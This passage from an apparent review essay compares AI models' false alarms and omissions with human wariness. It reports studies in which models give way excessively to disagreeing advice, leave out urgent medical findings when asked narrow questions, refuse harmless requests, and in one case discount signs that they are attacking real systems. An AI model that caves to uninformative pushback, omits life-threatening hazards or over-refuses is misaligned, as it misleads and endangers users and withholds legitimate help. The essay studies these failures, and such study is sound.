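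### Seeing faces in objects

People also see faces in clouds, coffee stains and electrical sockets. A common explanation is that seeing a face that isn't there is safer than overlooking a predator. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 pictures of such objects and marked where people see the faces. They then tested two versions of a standard face detector, each built on a different network, after further training on different pictures. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the marked faces and lower when it marks other places.

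| Further training on | MobileNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Faces in objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |

Training on animal faces clearly increased detections of faces in objects. Adding noise, blur or fog to pictures of human faces made little or no difference. Hamilton and colleagues say that the animal faces closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on faces in objects. That is right for ResNet-50, but the figure for MobileNet is closer to 30%.

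This experiment supports part of the evolutionary explanation. A learner that has to recognise owls and frogs as well as people needs a broader category of faces, which also includes more face-like objects such as teapots. But the experiment didn't vary the consequences of missing a face, so it doesn't test the smoke-detector principle. The score also counts finding the "face" in a teapot as a success, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. A detector that marked faces in ordinary kitchen scenes where people see none would score badly.

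Random patterns provide a better test of false alarms. Hamilton and colleagues reasoned that a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each in its own region. If each kind of feature turns up λ times per region on average, the chance that every region contains exactly the right feature and no others is

(λ × e^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴ × e^(−16λ)

This is highest when λ is 1/4. Simpler patterns rarely have all four features, and more complex ones have too many features in the wrong places. As predicted, both people and the finetuned detectors reported the most faces in patterns of medium complexity. This match is weak evidence for a shared cause, because almost any system that looks for a few parts in the right arrangement should show the same peak.

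### Giving way to disagreement

A model can also overreact to a sign that its own answer is wrong. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave each model advice from a fictitious second model, varying the adviser's answer and stated accuracy. They showed the model its own first answer in some runs and hid it in others, which would be impossible with people because they can't forget an answer on request.

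Gemma 3, the main model tested, changed its answer in 13% of cases when it could see its first answer, compared with 33% when it couldn't. It wasn't just copying the visible answer, because in a separate task with easy questions it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in place of its own. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, Gemma's tendency to keep that answer disappeared. People also become more confident in an option after choosing it, so this half of the behaviour is fairly human.

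Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. With two options and no other information, a careful reasoner should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table shows what Gemma did when the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
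|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often changed its answer when an adviser disagreed, even when the advice was uninformative because the adviser was right only half the time on questions with two options. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by almost exactly the right amount. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave the model at about 36%, and it would change its answer. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice.

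Finetuning on human ratings is again an obvious possible cause. Kumaran and colleagues reply that a model that flatters users should overweight agreement too, and that the models resisted advice when their confidence was high enough. This is evidence against simple flattery, but a model could still reasonably have learned to treat disagreement as a sign of error, because people who question a chatbot's answer have often found a mistake in it. It might then do so even when the prompt says that the adviser is guessing. The overreaction may also start before finetuning, since Gupta and colleagues found that pretrained models already switched readily towards a suggested answer.

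The models also may not have changed their beliefs. The researchers measured confidence from the probability of each answer, and that probability would shift in the same way if a model kept its opinion but had learned to give in. McKay and Efferson's warning about inferring beliefs from behaviour applies here too. The "criticism" was also very mild, since the adviser only gave a different answer.

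### Silence about real hazards

Overreaction to harmless input does not seem to come from general caution, because models can also fail to report real dangers. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested models on 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each one mentioned a lump in the lung and a second, urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung that was putting pressure on the heart. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the urgent one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

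Larger and newer models didn't reliably do better. In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely mentioned the urgent finding when asked about the lump, and GPT-5 never did, although only nine pairs of GPT-5's answers were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting the finding in 96% of cases even when the instructions forbade it to mention anything besides the lump.

Shin compares this to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In a later version, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for lumps failed to report a picture of a gorilla on it. But people in those studies usually can't say afterwards that there was a gorilla, whereas the models may have detected the second finding and left it out because nobody asked for it. Shin also thinks the mechanisms differ, and suggests that a narrow question limits what a model includes in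 its answer. When the models were asked only about the lump, their answers were shortest and omissions were most common. Some models mentioned the hazard again when more questions led to longer answers.

Following instructions is a fair explanation for leaving out a collapsed lung when the prompt says "report only the nodule". It is a poor excuse when the prompt asks for a detailed work-up, because a sentence about the lung takes a few seconds to read, and omitting it could be fatal to the patient. By the smoke-detector rule, a model should mention such a finding even if it is probably wrong, and these models had even less reason to omit it because it was in the text they were given.

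A second model can catch the omissions. Shin gave GPT-4o mini's reports and the original descriptions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked what was missing. Claude found all 24 urgent findings. It also raised false alarms for three of 24 patients who had no second finding, which is a small drawback by the same rule.

### General wariness or separate thresholds?

The evidence on AI systems looks more like a collection of separate reactions than general wariness, which would make a person worry about lions, strangers and their own mistakes alike. GPT-4o gave too much weight to a disagreeing adviser, yet left out most of the life-threatening findings in Shin's test. Its false alarms on the same images also varied with the instructions. Shin showed it 11 chest images with nothing added. It reported an object that wasn't there in 36% of them when asked to describe everything, including anything artificial,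 but in none when asked to count ribs. Claude Mythos 5 also wasn't wary where it mattered most, as it discounted signs that it was attacking real systems.

A few results hint at something broader. Llama 2 refused more than the other models on all three of Plaza-del-Arco's tasks, even the one about logic, and Lu's safety training briefly made refusing a question about hurricanes more likely. But these are all refusals, so they could come from overusing one response rather than from a higher estimate of danger. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots lean towards "no" and towards inaction, which could also have either explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 was unusually ready to report hazards, but Shin didn't test whether it also refused more harmless requests or gave way more easily to criticism.

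To find general wariness, researchers would need to test the same models on several kinds of alarm. For each kind, they could state the penalties for a miss and a false alarm, ask the model how likely harm is, and see whether it raises the alarm. A model that consistently overestimated danger would have mistaken beliefs, while one that estimated danger accurately but consistently raised the alarm when harm was too unlikely to justify it would be wary in the smoke detector's sense. Stating the penalties is feasible, since stated rewards have already changed how often models admit ignorance. If errors on one kind of alarm didn't predict errors on another, developers would have to correct each kind separately.
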